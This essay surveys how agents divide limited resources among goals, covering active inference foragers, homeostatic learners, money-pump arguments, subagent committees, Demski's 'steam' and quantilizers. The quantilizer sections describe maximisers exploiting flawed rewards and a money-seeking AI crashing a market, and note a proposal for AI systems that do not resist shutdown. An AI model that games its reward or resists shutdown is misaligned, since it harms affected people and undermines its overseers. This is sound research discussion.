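The theory uses precision to explain attention. *An Active Inference Model of Covert and Overt Visual Attention* (2025) defines precision as the inverse of a signal's variance, and treats attention as the process of adjusting it. In Grimbly and colleagues' foragers, precision is the chance that a reading is correct. An agent that considers six levels of thirst equally likely and then reads "empty" becomes 65% sure that it is empty at a precision of 0.65, and 90% sure at 0.90.

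Precision doesn't have to be a limited resource that an agent divides among its needs. Timmer (2024), in *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, built Hydar, a microscopic simulated animal that needs food and a comfortable temperature. The design follows the neuroscientist Mark Solms's proposal that precision determines which need an animal feels and attends to. Hydar estimates the precision of each signal from that signal's own errors. When Timmer added noise to one outside sensor and then to the other, the estimates followed the noise closely. Precision here is a judgement about how far to trust a signal, so an agent that judges accurately can't shift precision between signals as it likes. The idea of a budget applies only if an agent can make one signal more precise by making others less precise.

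### A forager with 2.60 units of precision

Grimbly and colleagues, including Solms, built such a budget into the forager they described in August 2026. It lives on a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Hunger and thirst worsen at every step unless the agent eats or drinks. Either need can kill it, but suffocation can't in this version. The agent plans three steps ahead and has to learn what its readings mean.

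The attentive agent gives 0.90 to its most urgent signal and about 0.567 to each of the other three, while an even-handed agent gives all four 0.65. A third agent uses the same uneven split but gives the 0.90 to its least urgent signal.

An attempt counts as a success if the agent is alive after 60 steps. Grimbly and colleagues ran each agent on 11 layouts, with 32 runs per layout and 100 attempts per run. The attentive agent had a success rate of 0.414, and the even-handed one 0.199. The agent that favoured the least urgent signal did worse than the even-handed one, with a 95% interval of 0.108 to 0.181. The task is hard, since even an agent that knew how its world worked reached only about 0.66.

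The "twice as good" result depends on the choice of layouts. No agent survived on the layouts with the most distant food or water, and the even-handed agent never survived on those of middling difficulty. On the five easy layouts, the attentive agent survived 69.6% of the time, 29 percentage points more than the even-handed one. Grimbly and colleagues also left out a twelfth layout after seeing the results, but including it would have widened the gap.

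### Does it see better or choose better?

Precision could help by sharpening the signal, which gives the agent better beliefs about its body. It could also help in planning, because the planner uses the precisions to predict what the agent will observe, and this changes how much each need counts.

The second effect is easy to miss, and it follows from the arithmetic. In the August runs, Grimbly and colleagues switched off information gain, so the agent scored plans only by how much it would like the readings they led to. Suppose a plan improves the agent's hunger by an amount worth 4 if readings were always correct. If a reading is correct with probability κ, and otherwise shows one of the five wrong levels at random, the planner expects only part of that improvement to show up:

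expected advantage = 4 × (κ − (1 − κ)/5)

The multiplier is 0.58 when κ is 0.65, 0.88 when κ is 0.90, and 0.48 when κ is 0.567. So if hunger is most urgent, the attentive agent's planner weights hunger almost twice as heavily as thirst, though the agent's preferences haven't changed. The four multipliers add up to 2.32 under either split. A fixed perception budget therefore also works as a fixed motivation budget if the planner's model of its sensors is accurate.

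The agent picks plans partly at random, with better ones more likely. The supplement to the paper sets the parameter that controls this randomness to 1. The main text gives 16, which would leave almost no randomness. With the supplement's value, an advantage of 4 × 0.58 makes the food plan about 10 times as likely as its rival. The attentive agent's advantage of 4 × 0.88 makes it about 34 times as likely, so that agent is more decisive about its most urgent need.

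Grimbly and colleagues tested separately how uneven precisions affected the attentive agent's beliefs and its planner. When the uneven precisions informed its beliefs but the planner used 0.65 for every signal, survival fell by 20 points, which removed about half the benefit. When only the planner used the uneven precisions, the agent survived 86.5% of the time on the easy layouts, compared with 69.6% for the full agent, though the sample was smaller and the difference could be chance. The effect on the planner seems to be enough by itself to produce the benefit.

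The planner mattered even more when the agent was slow to revise its initial assumptions about what its readings meant. In one such setting, the full agent survived 90.5% of the time, the agent with the even planner 2.3%, and the even-handed agent never. The agent that favoured the least urgent signal survived 49.2% of the time, far better than an even split. This result fits poorly with the idea that precision must go to the right need.

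A variant from the October experiments supports the same conclusion. The agent treated its most urgent signal as more accurate than the others, although all its signals were equally accurate. On six layouts, it still survived for 33 percentage points more of each episode than the even-handed agent. This is hard to explain if the benefit comes from allocating scarce sensing capacity well, but it makes sense if precision acts as a weight on the needs.

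### Changing the budget and the rule

Grimbly and colleagues varied the budget from 1.5 to 4.0. The attentive agent led by 32 to 56 points throughout, but both agents did best near 2.60 and got worse with more, which is odd for a scarce resource. The shadow price of precision was apparently negative above 2.60, meaning that another unit made the agent worse off. Grimbly and colleagues suggest that very precise predictions make the planner commit too strongly to one plan. At a budget of 4, their rule left the signal it was meant to favour at 0.90 while the others reached 1.0, so the results at that end of the range are weak evidence about the value of attending to an urgent need.

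They also tested whether the agent needs to keep shifting its attention. On easy layouts, where hunger was the main threat, an agent that always favoured hunger matched the attentive one at 0.83. When the more pressing need alternated between food and water, the attentive agent was 23.5 points ahead. A fixed priority was good enough when the same need stayed more pressing, much as Bryson's ranked list of drives was in most of Tyrrell's worlds.

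The attentive agent's advantage shrank as food became less reliable. When each food square had a small chance of turning to poison as the agent stepped onto it, the attentive agent led by 34 points at the lowest rate tested and by 4 at the highest.

This budget is a flow, and Grimbly and colleagues chose both its size and the 0.90 by hand. They didn't compare their rule with the best possible allocation or with one the agent had learned. A gridworld this small can show that a simple rule for moving precision around is enough to keep an agent alive more often than an even split does, with everything else held constant, but it can't show that animals use this mechanism. Grimbly and colleagues make the same point, and their October study illustrates it, since raising an agent's preference for food or water can also improve survival without any budget.

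The two methods affected the agent differently. On the original layouts, precision gave the agent more certain beliefs about its body, while preferences kept its most endangered need further from the fatal level. Preferences also led the agent to visit fewer bodily states, so it learned less about the rest. An experimenter could look for such differences in an animal. On 24 new difficult layouts, preferences had an average effect of −0.008, and their largest benefit came on easy layouts. These results did not confirm an earlier sign that preferences helped most where the agent was struggling.

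### Learning to balance several needs without a budget

Most recent agents with several needs learn from changes in drive, following Keramati and Gutkin, rather than dividing a resource among those needs. Yoshida and colleagues' review describes versions that work from camera images and control real robots. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent can also observe a partner's internal state.

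One question is whether to combine the needs before or after learning. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents that had to keep four internal variables at a level of 5. One had a single learner, rewarded for the total reduction in drive. The other had a learner for each variable. Each learner scored every possible move by its own reward, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total score.

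The agent with four learners stabilised its variables sooner than the agent with one. It also needed almost no random exploration, while the single learner needed a carefully chosen amount. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner's goal leads the others to explore. When the agent goes to get water, for example, its food learner ends up somewhere new. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a level neither agent had encountered. The single learner lost control of the other three variables and didn't clearly recover, while the four learners kept control of them.

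Because the four rewards are separate, thirst no longer makes food less rewarding. The needs compete only when the agent adds up the scores. This method was evidently more robust, although it doesn't perfectly maximise the total, because each learner scores a move as if that learner would also choose all the later moves.

Balance may also depend on how far ahead an agent looks. In earlier work by Berto, Costa and colleagues, described in their *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), agents that made long-term decisions balanced several needs, though no allocation rule forced them to, while short-sighted agents favoured one need at the expense of the rest.

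*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces bodily needs with seven values, including achievement, pleasure and looking after the home. A language model proposes goals for an agent in a simulated household, then criticises them in response to a second prompt, and a conventional planner works out the steps. The agent's personality is a fixed list of weights, and it tries to maximise the weighted sum of gains on the seven values. Repeating a similar action brings a smaller gain each time, which discourages the agent from cleaning the same table over and over. This is ordinary utility maximisation with diminishing returns, and giving one value more weight does not reduce the weight of the others.

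The agent scored 17.1 on this measure and used about 16 kinds of action, while an agent driven by needs scored 11.9 and used 10. But without the critic it scored only 12.4, so most of the gain seems to come from revising plans. Its behaviour matched its assigned personality no better than the simplest rival's did. A language model assigned the scores, though people who compared pairs of runs largely agreed with them.

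### Drives that vote

*The Mind in the Wheel* (SlimeMoldTimeMold, 2025), a series of blog posts on psychology, treats each drive as a separate controller, or "governor". Like a thermostat, a governor measures one thing and tries to correct any error. The hunger governor votes for eating, and the pain governor votes against touching a hot stove. Each casts more votes when its error is larger. Votes below a threshold don't count, so a slightly hungry person stays on the sofa. The action with the most votes wins if its lead is large enough.

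The series presents this as an alternative to the view that people maximise happiness, since no governor votes for happiness. But it also suggests that a governor's votes may depend on how much it expects an action to change its error. In that case, choosing the action with the most votes is the same as choosing the action that most reduces the sum of the errors. An agent that looks one step ahead makes the same choice under Keramati and Gutkin's formula with m = 1. Separate controllers can therefore act together as a maximiser, and only the threshold, the required lead and any limit on votes would make their behaviour differ from a maximiser's.

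SlimeMoldTimeMold leaves open whether votes are conserved, meaning that a governor must divide them among the actions it supports. Suppose hunger has 100 votes and thirst has 60, and there are ten dishes to eat but only one thing to drink. If hunger has to split its votes evenly, each dish gets 10 and the person drinks, but if it can give all 100 to every dish, the person eats. Tyrrell found the problem with splitting in Maes's network, where a need lost influence because the animal had more ways to satisfy it. A governor could avoid this by putting all its votes on one dish, but SlimeMoldTimeMold thinks it more likely that governors support many actions at once.

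The series accepts that, because of the required lead, someone with 151 votes for coffee and 152 for catching the bus will stand still and miss the bus. When Richman and colleagues' mice were about equally hungry and thirsty, they nearly always repeated their previous choice instead of standing still. This suggests that the current activity has an advantage rather than that a new one must win by a margin.

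The voting rules are speculation, and a later part of the series lists them among the laws psychologists still have to discover. *Re SMTM*, a reply to the series, agrees that people have innate drives and that learning how they work should be a priority. It objects to making feedback control the single principle behind the whole brain, which may not have one.

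## Energy and steam in agent foundations, 2016 to 2026

A set of voting drives can act differently from a utility maximiser. Researchers in agent foundations, who study what goal-directed systems are and how they should reason, have a standard argument that this is a mistake. They argue that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will in some situation pay for something it could have kept for free.

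### The money pump

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a new professor and a corrupt dean in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers C to A because it pays much more, but prefers B to C and A to B because the higher rank carries more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor holds A again, is $60 poorer, and would pay to swap for C again.

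Gustafsson uses such cases to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Under independence, mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third shouldn't change which is better. Continuity rules out, roughly, prospects that are infinitely better than others. He finds money pumps against violations of the first three axioms, and something close to a money pump against violations of continuity.

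A professor who looked ahead would escape the dean by refusing the second swap, because he would foresee paying to get A back at the end and would prefer to stop at C. Gustafsson responds by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20, with no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if he refuses that too, to swap A for C. The professor knows that he would accept C at the last step, so the second step is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and A minus $20. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays, although he could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

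### When choices depend on the remaining budget

Suppose an agent has a stock of energy that refills overnight. In the morning it would pay a coin to swap a magazine for a difficult book. By evening it is low on energy and would pay a coin to swap back. A trader who visits every morning and evening earns two coins a day, and the agent ends each day with the magazine it started with.

The obvious reply is that the trader has provided a service. A difficult book is worth more to a reader with 8 units of energy left than to one with 2, so the description of the outcome should include the remaining energy. Suppose the book is worth 5 and the magazine 3 when the agent has 8 units left, and the book is worth 1 and the magazine 2 when it has 2 units left. One utility function then fits the agent's choices. The agent pays for the book when it has the energy to read it and for the magazine when it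 doesn't.

The reply fails if the agent never gets to read anything. Suppose that choosing a difficult book uses 6 units of energy and choosing a magazine uses none. The trader sells the agent the book, which reduces the agent's energy from 8 units to 2, and sells it the magazine a minute later. The agent has lost two coins and most of a day's energy. It could have avoided this by looking one trade ahead, so its budget makes it exploitable only if it also fails to look ahead.

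Describing the outcomes in more detail can make even this agent count as a utility maximiser. If whatever the agent does in each situation has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, it maximises utility perfectly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Rohin Shah's version of the objection. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so learning that a system maximises utility doesn't show that it has goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts that even a creature that just twitches counts as a maximiser on this definition. But it argues that an agent that cares about things will best promote them by valuing them consistently, so there is still some pressure towards coherence.

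Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, which limits how finely anyone may divide outcomes. This rule seems to me the right test for an energy budget, though he doesn't apply it to one.

A change in energy can justify a change in preference if it affects how much the agent gets out of an activity, such as reading a book, but not if it only changes which goal is ahead at the moment. In Maes's network, for example, an animal that has just taken a bite may turn away from the food while it is still hungry. The food is as valuable as before, so a trader could charge the animal for changing its mind.

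### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a system without a utility function can still be safe from money pumps, which are series of trades that return an agent to where it started, but poorer. His example is an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. It isn't indifferent, since an indifferent agent would swap freely. Wentworth models it as a committee of two subagents, parts with preferences of their own. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a trade. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings. The committee can't be money-pumped, because some member would have to accept a trade that left it worse off.

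The committee model also covers preferences that depend on the path an agent has taken. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He splits "New York" into two states, one for each route, and keeps splitting states until the preferences no longer depend on the past. The traveller can't move directly between the two New Yorks, so never has to choose between them. A financial market's choices similarly depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which outsiders can't see from prices alone, and the traders won't spontaneously vote to redistribute that wealth.

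A divided energy budget is hidden in the same way. Two animals with identical needs may act differently at the same pool because one has allotted most of its energy to food. But the committee model requires consent, which many allocation rules do not. It therefore fits Hayek, whose modules trade voluntarily, better than Maes's network, where rescaling takes activation from a module whether or not that module benefits.

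In 2023 Wentworth withdrew part of the argument after Nate Soares, another researcher in the field, persuaded him that such committees pass up gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) has two friends, John and David, sharing a pizza and receiving random offers to replace it:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

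John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before the offers start, they can agree that each will sometimes waive his veto. They can choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

Suppose David and John would otherwise end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. The agreement moves 10 points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, leaving 20%, 30% and 50%. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. The committee can keep gaining from such deals until none remain, and then it behaves like a single utility maximiser.

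The post presents this as an intuitive argument and lists its gaps. The argument assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* separates two standards that the earlier argument treated as one. A system can be immune to money pumps without taking every certain gain, and the Wentworth character thinks that real systems often meet the first standard but rarely the second.

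An agent whose goals have fixed, separate shares may therefore be safe from exploitation by traders and still waste opportunities. If part of hunger's share could be lent to thirst today and repaid tomorrow, both needs might be better met. Enough lending would bring the shares close to the division that equalises marginal returns. Some designers might prefer to forbid such lending. Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and the 2023 argument suggests that such a system would have an incentive to complete its preferences.

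### Steam as a third currency

Abram Demski's *Steam* (2022) proposes steam as a quantity for describing agents, alongside probability and utility. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, developed the concept in discussion with Sahil Kulshrestha, whom he credits with much of it. An idea has little steam while someone is idly considering it, more when they start to plan, and more still when they act. At full steam, it takes up all their time. Demski calls steam a possible opposite of slack, the absence of binding constraints on behaviour.

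He describes the post as informal and speculative and offers several interpretations of steam without choosing between them. These interpretations differ on whether steam is limited.

The simplest reading is that steam is the agent's credence that it will do something. Someone who resists a cookie gains evidence that they are a person who resists cookies, so the plan to eat well gains steam. Credence has a fixed total when the options exclude one another, since the chances of spending this evening at home, at the gym or at the cinema add up to 1. But credences in compatible plans can add up to more than 1, since a person can be 90% sure of exercising tomorrow and 90% sure of phoning a friend. Credence can also be high without motivation, as when a prisoner is certain of staying in the cell.

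Another reading is that steam is the force that moves the probabilities of actions away from their starting values. For an agent that searches through possible plans, the starting point is the order in which it would consider them, and the steam it spends is its search time. Companies spend steam on research and development, and societies spend it on the issues they are arguing about. Demski takes a precise version of this reading from work on quantilizers.

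### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper as a safer alternative to a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives the example of a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would cause a crash if that paid best. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from what is left.

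Here is a case with q = 0.1 and invented numbers:

| Plan | Expected profit | Base probability | Probability for the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the market and profit from it | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Trade on excellent research | 50 | 3.9% | 39% |
| Trade on ordinary research | 20 | 16% | 60% |
| Buy an index fund | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Trade on rumours | −5 | 30% | 0 |

The top two plans account for 4% of the base probability, so the quantilizer fills the remaining 6% from ordinary research. It then multiplies everything it has kept by 10. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

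Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. If c(a) is the harm that the action does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is at most ten times what the base distribution would cause, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. No other rule with the same guarantee can achieve more expected utility. A rule that made some action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. The best rule therefore multiplies the probabilities of the most useful actions by ten and drops the rest.

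Suppose a crash costs other people 10,000. The expected harm is 10 under the base distribution, 100 for the quantilizer and 10,000 for the maximiser. The quantilizer raises expected profit from about 10 to only about 42, so it does more harm than good. A tenfold increase in expected harm is acceptable only when the harm is small to begin with. If people crashed the market one time in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the quantilizer's expected harm would be 1.

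Measured as steam, the limit is log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. Each extra bit halves the fraction of actions that the agent considers and doubles the bound on harm. If the bits are a flow, with 3.3 new ones for every decision, a particular pair of actions can become up to 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of six up to a million times. If they are a stock, and the same 3.3 bits have to cover the whole sequence, it can become at most ten times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when normal human actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

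Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee helps. He splits true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an implicit part the designer left out. Quantilization gives the best guarantee when the implicit part has a ceiling, because the written reward then can't understate performance by much. When the implicit part has only a floor, pure imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee. When it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee.

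Carey then tested programs on three video games with flawed rewards. The maximisers exploited the flaws in all three. In one, a simulated hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human games, did better than the maximisers in every game. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game with a theoretical guarantee. The programs only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain the gap. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the subject, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

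### Trusting oneself to finish

In his remaining interpretation, Demski treats steam as a currency for coordination. A vote can settle a question for a society because everyone knows that everyone else will accept the result, and an agent may need something similar to coordinate with its future self. He imagines an agent that is good at puzzles but doesn't believe that it is. It avoids puzzles, gives up early, and would bet against itself, so for most purposes it is bad at puzzles. An agent that knows it is good at puzzles, but doesn't know that it knows this, has much the same trouble because it expects its later self to give up. Demski suggests that willpower may be mostly self-trust.

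Relying on this kind of self-trust successfully should increase it, so it isn't a stock that gets used up. This suggestion resembles the claim that willpower runs out only for people who think it is limited, a claim that Vohs and colleagues' data did not support.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, explains motivation without any such force in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (last revised July 2026). In his account, thoughts have a valence that makes them motivating or demotivating. Someone lying in bed is attracted both to the thought of being up and to the feel of the pillow. They describe the first as what they want and the second as an obstacle, but both work in the same way. Byrnes attributes mental tiredness to an innate drive to minimise deliberate control of attention, so a person could tire without using up a supply of energy.

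### Does finite steam cure procrastination?

Demski thinks that losing steam can be useful because it helps with the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it ever presses a button. Today it reasons that it will certainly press the button tomorrow, so it loses nothing by waiting. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. Demski suggests that an agent can't keep delaying like this if it has finite steam and must allocate it carefully.

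Whether he is right depends on details that the post leaves open. Suppose pressing the button takes 3 units of steam:

| Supply of steam | Cost of waiting a day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 new units every day | none | may wait forever |
| 5 units that keep until used | none | may wait forever |
| 5 units, losing 1 each day | none until day 3, then the chance to press | presses by day 3 |
| 5 new units every day, with 3 reserved for the button until it is pressed | whatever the 3 units could do elsewhere | presses at once, if they have another use |

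The second row shows that a finite supply is not enough. In the third row, the agent has 3 units left on day 3 and knows it will have only 2 on day 4, so it can no longer believe that it will press the button then. Any other deadline would work as well. The last row is closest to Demski's remark about careful allocation, since a firm intention ties up steam that other goals could use.

In both successful cases, steam works by penalising delay, and a utility maximiser can solve the problem in the same way. If it values a reward tomorrow at 99% of a reward today, it presses the button now. It also presses now if it believes there is a 5% chance that it will forget, because waiting is then worth 0.95 and pressing is worth 1. Draining steam also has a drawback, because if an emergency on day 2 used up 2 units, the agent would never be able to press the button.

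### Physical energy and the theory of agents

The blogger tailcalled made a more literal case for energy in *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* (2024). In the usual picture, an agent takes in information, updates its beliefs and picks the best action, and energy is just another part of the world. Tailcalled argues that an agent that tries to capture all the information it receives will be overwhelmed. In a video of moving cubes, the scratches and lighting may contain more information than the motion does, but the motion involves far more energy. An agent that attended to things in proportion to their energy would notice the cubes first.

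Commenters objected that most energy is useless to an agent, such as the vast amount in the oceans that nobody can extract, and that what matters is free energy, the part available to do work. Tailcalled agreed that free energy is especially important but said it is cheap, and that someone with a power outlet and a snack cabinet is hardly constrained by it. Another commenter thought that agents learn what matters by handling things, as children do when they knock over blocks. Tailcalled replied that handling the cubes also scratches them, so a model that predicts the results of its actions has to predict the scratches too.

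Tailcalled admits that nobody has shown how to train a program to track energy in pictures. The principle also has a problem, because a smoke alarm or a signature on a contract can matter more than anything else in the room while involving very little energy. And if energy hardly constrains people, it can't be the scarce quantity that their goals compete for. Tailcalled's proposal is about which parts of the world deserve attention and doesn't explain how an agent divides effort among its goals. Kiefer (2025) ties energy more closely to motivation in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, arguing that real desire depends on the physics of an agent's body and that digital simulations of agents lack such desire.

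In 2025, Richard Ngo compared expected utility maximisation with active inference, focusing on the separation between beliefs and goals. A utility maximiser stores the two separately, while an active inference agent treats a goal as a prediction that it acts to make true. Demski compares this agent to a quantilizer, because both start with a distribution over what they will do and shift it towards success. But he finds it harder to say which quantity in an active inference agent is the steam.

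### Leaving some of the budget unspent

Steam pushes an agent towards a plan, and slack leaves it free to change the plan. *Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains*, a post from March 2026, looks for slack in bacteria. As bacterial cells get larger, their ribosomes and RNA take up a growing share of the space, while in the smallest cells DNA and membrane crowd out everything else. Free space is greatest in between, at about the size of well-studied species such as *E. coli*. The post suggests that this free space lets cells add ribosomes when food is plentiful and limits the damage waste products do before the cell gets rid of them.

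The post argues by analogy with cells that people should leave gaps in their schedules. Each new commitment takes up only a little slack, but it gains steam, and a busy person has less time to work out how to drop it. The analogy is loose, as a commenter also felt, and the post calls its general conclusion speculative.

A maximiser that expected surprises would also keep part of its budget in reserve. Suppose the last 3 units would add 2 to the value of today's projects, but there is a 20% chance of an emergency in which they would be worth 20. Keeping them is worth 4 on average, so the agent should keep them. Slack differs from ordinary planning only when the agent can't list the possible surprises or estimate their odds. Maes's network could not hold such a reserve, because it rescales activation to the full total on every cycle.

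### What an allocating agent gains and loses

An agent with limited steam has a good reason to persist that an ideal maximiser lacks. Demski points out that reversing course takes more steam when an agent has already pushed hard in one direction. If the agent has no steam left for rethinking, carrying on is rational, even though it looks like the sunk-cost fallacy. This reason weakens as the supply of steam grows. A maximiser that could think without using any steam would reconsider everything at each moment, and would stay on course only if its plan were still the best or switching itself took a lot of resources.

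An agent can also be too responsive. In *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, a simulated agent moves around a plane with several goals and always follows whichever is strongest at that moment. With three places to visit, it made regular rounds. When the programmer attached a weak but constant reward to the agent itself, like a smartphone in a pocket, it kept zigzagging and returning to goals it had just met. A strong new goal drew it away from all three old ones. A maximiser would also change its plans for a valuable new goal, but it wouldn't give up a larger reward for a trivial one.

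An agent that divides limited attention among its goals can be exploited even if its preferences aren't circular. If it has 10 units of attention a day and uses 1 to consider and refuse each offer, ten worthless offers leave it with none for its own goals. Beaudoin and Sloman's filter defends against this by rejecting most demands before the agent thinks about them. The ideal maximiser of decision theory needs no filter because thinking uses none of its resources, but any real program that approximates it has the same weakness.

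A budget can limit how far an agent goes. A maximiser that has pressed its button and is 99.9% sure that it worked may go on using resources to raise that to 99.99%. An agent that has given the task 5 units stops when they are gone. However, the budget limits only the resources it covers. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might still build a maximiser, since that would be a very effective way to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to do so if such delegation is bizarre under its base distribution.

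A quantilizer's base distribution also makes it easier to predict. If people never take some action, a quantilizer based on their behaviour never takes it either, whatever its utility function. Someone who knows a maximiser's utility function can predict what it will aim for, but may not predict its methods. Agents with a hidden stock of energy are harder to predict than either. The reader who reads a book in the morning and a magazine in the evening seems fickle to anyone who can't see how much energy it has left.
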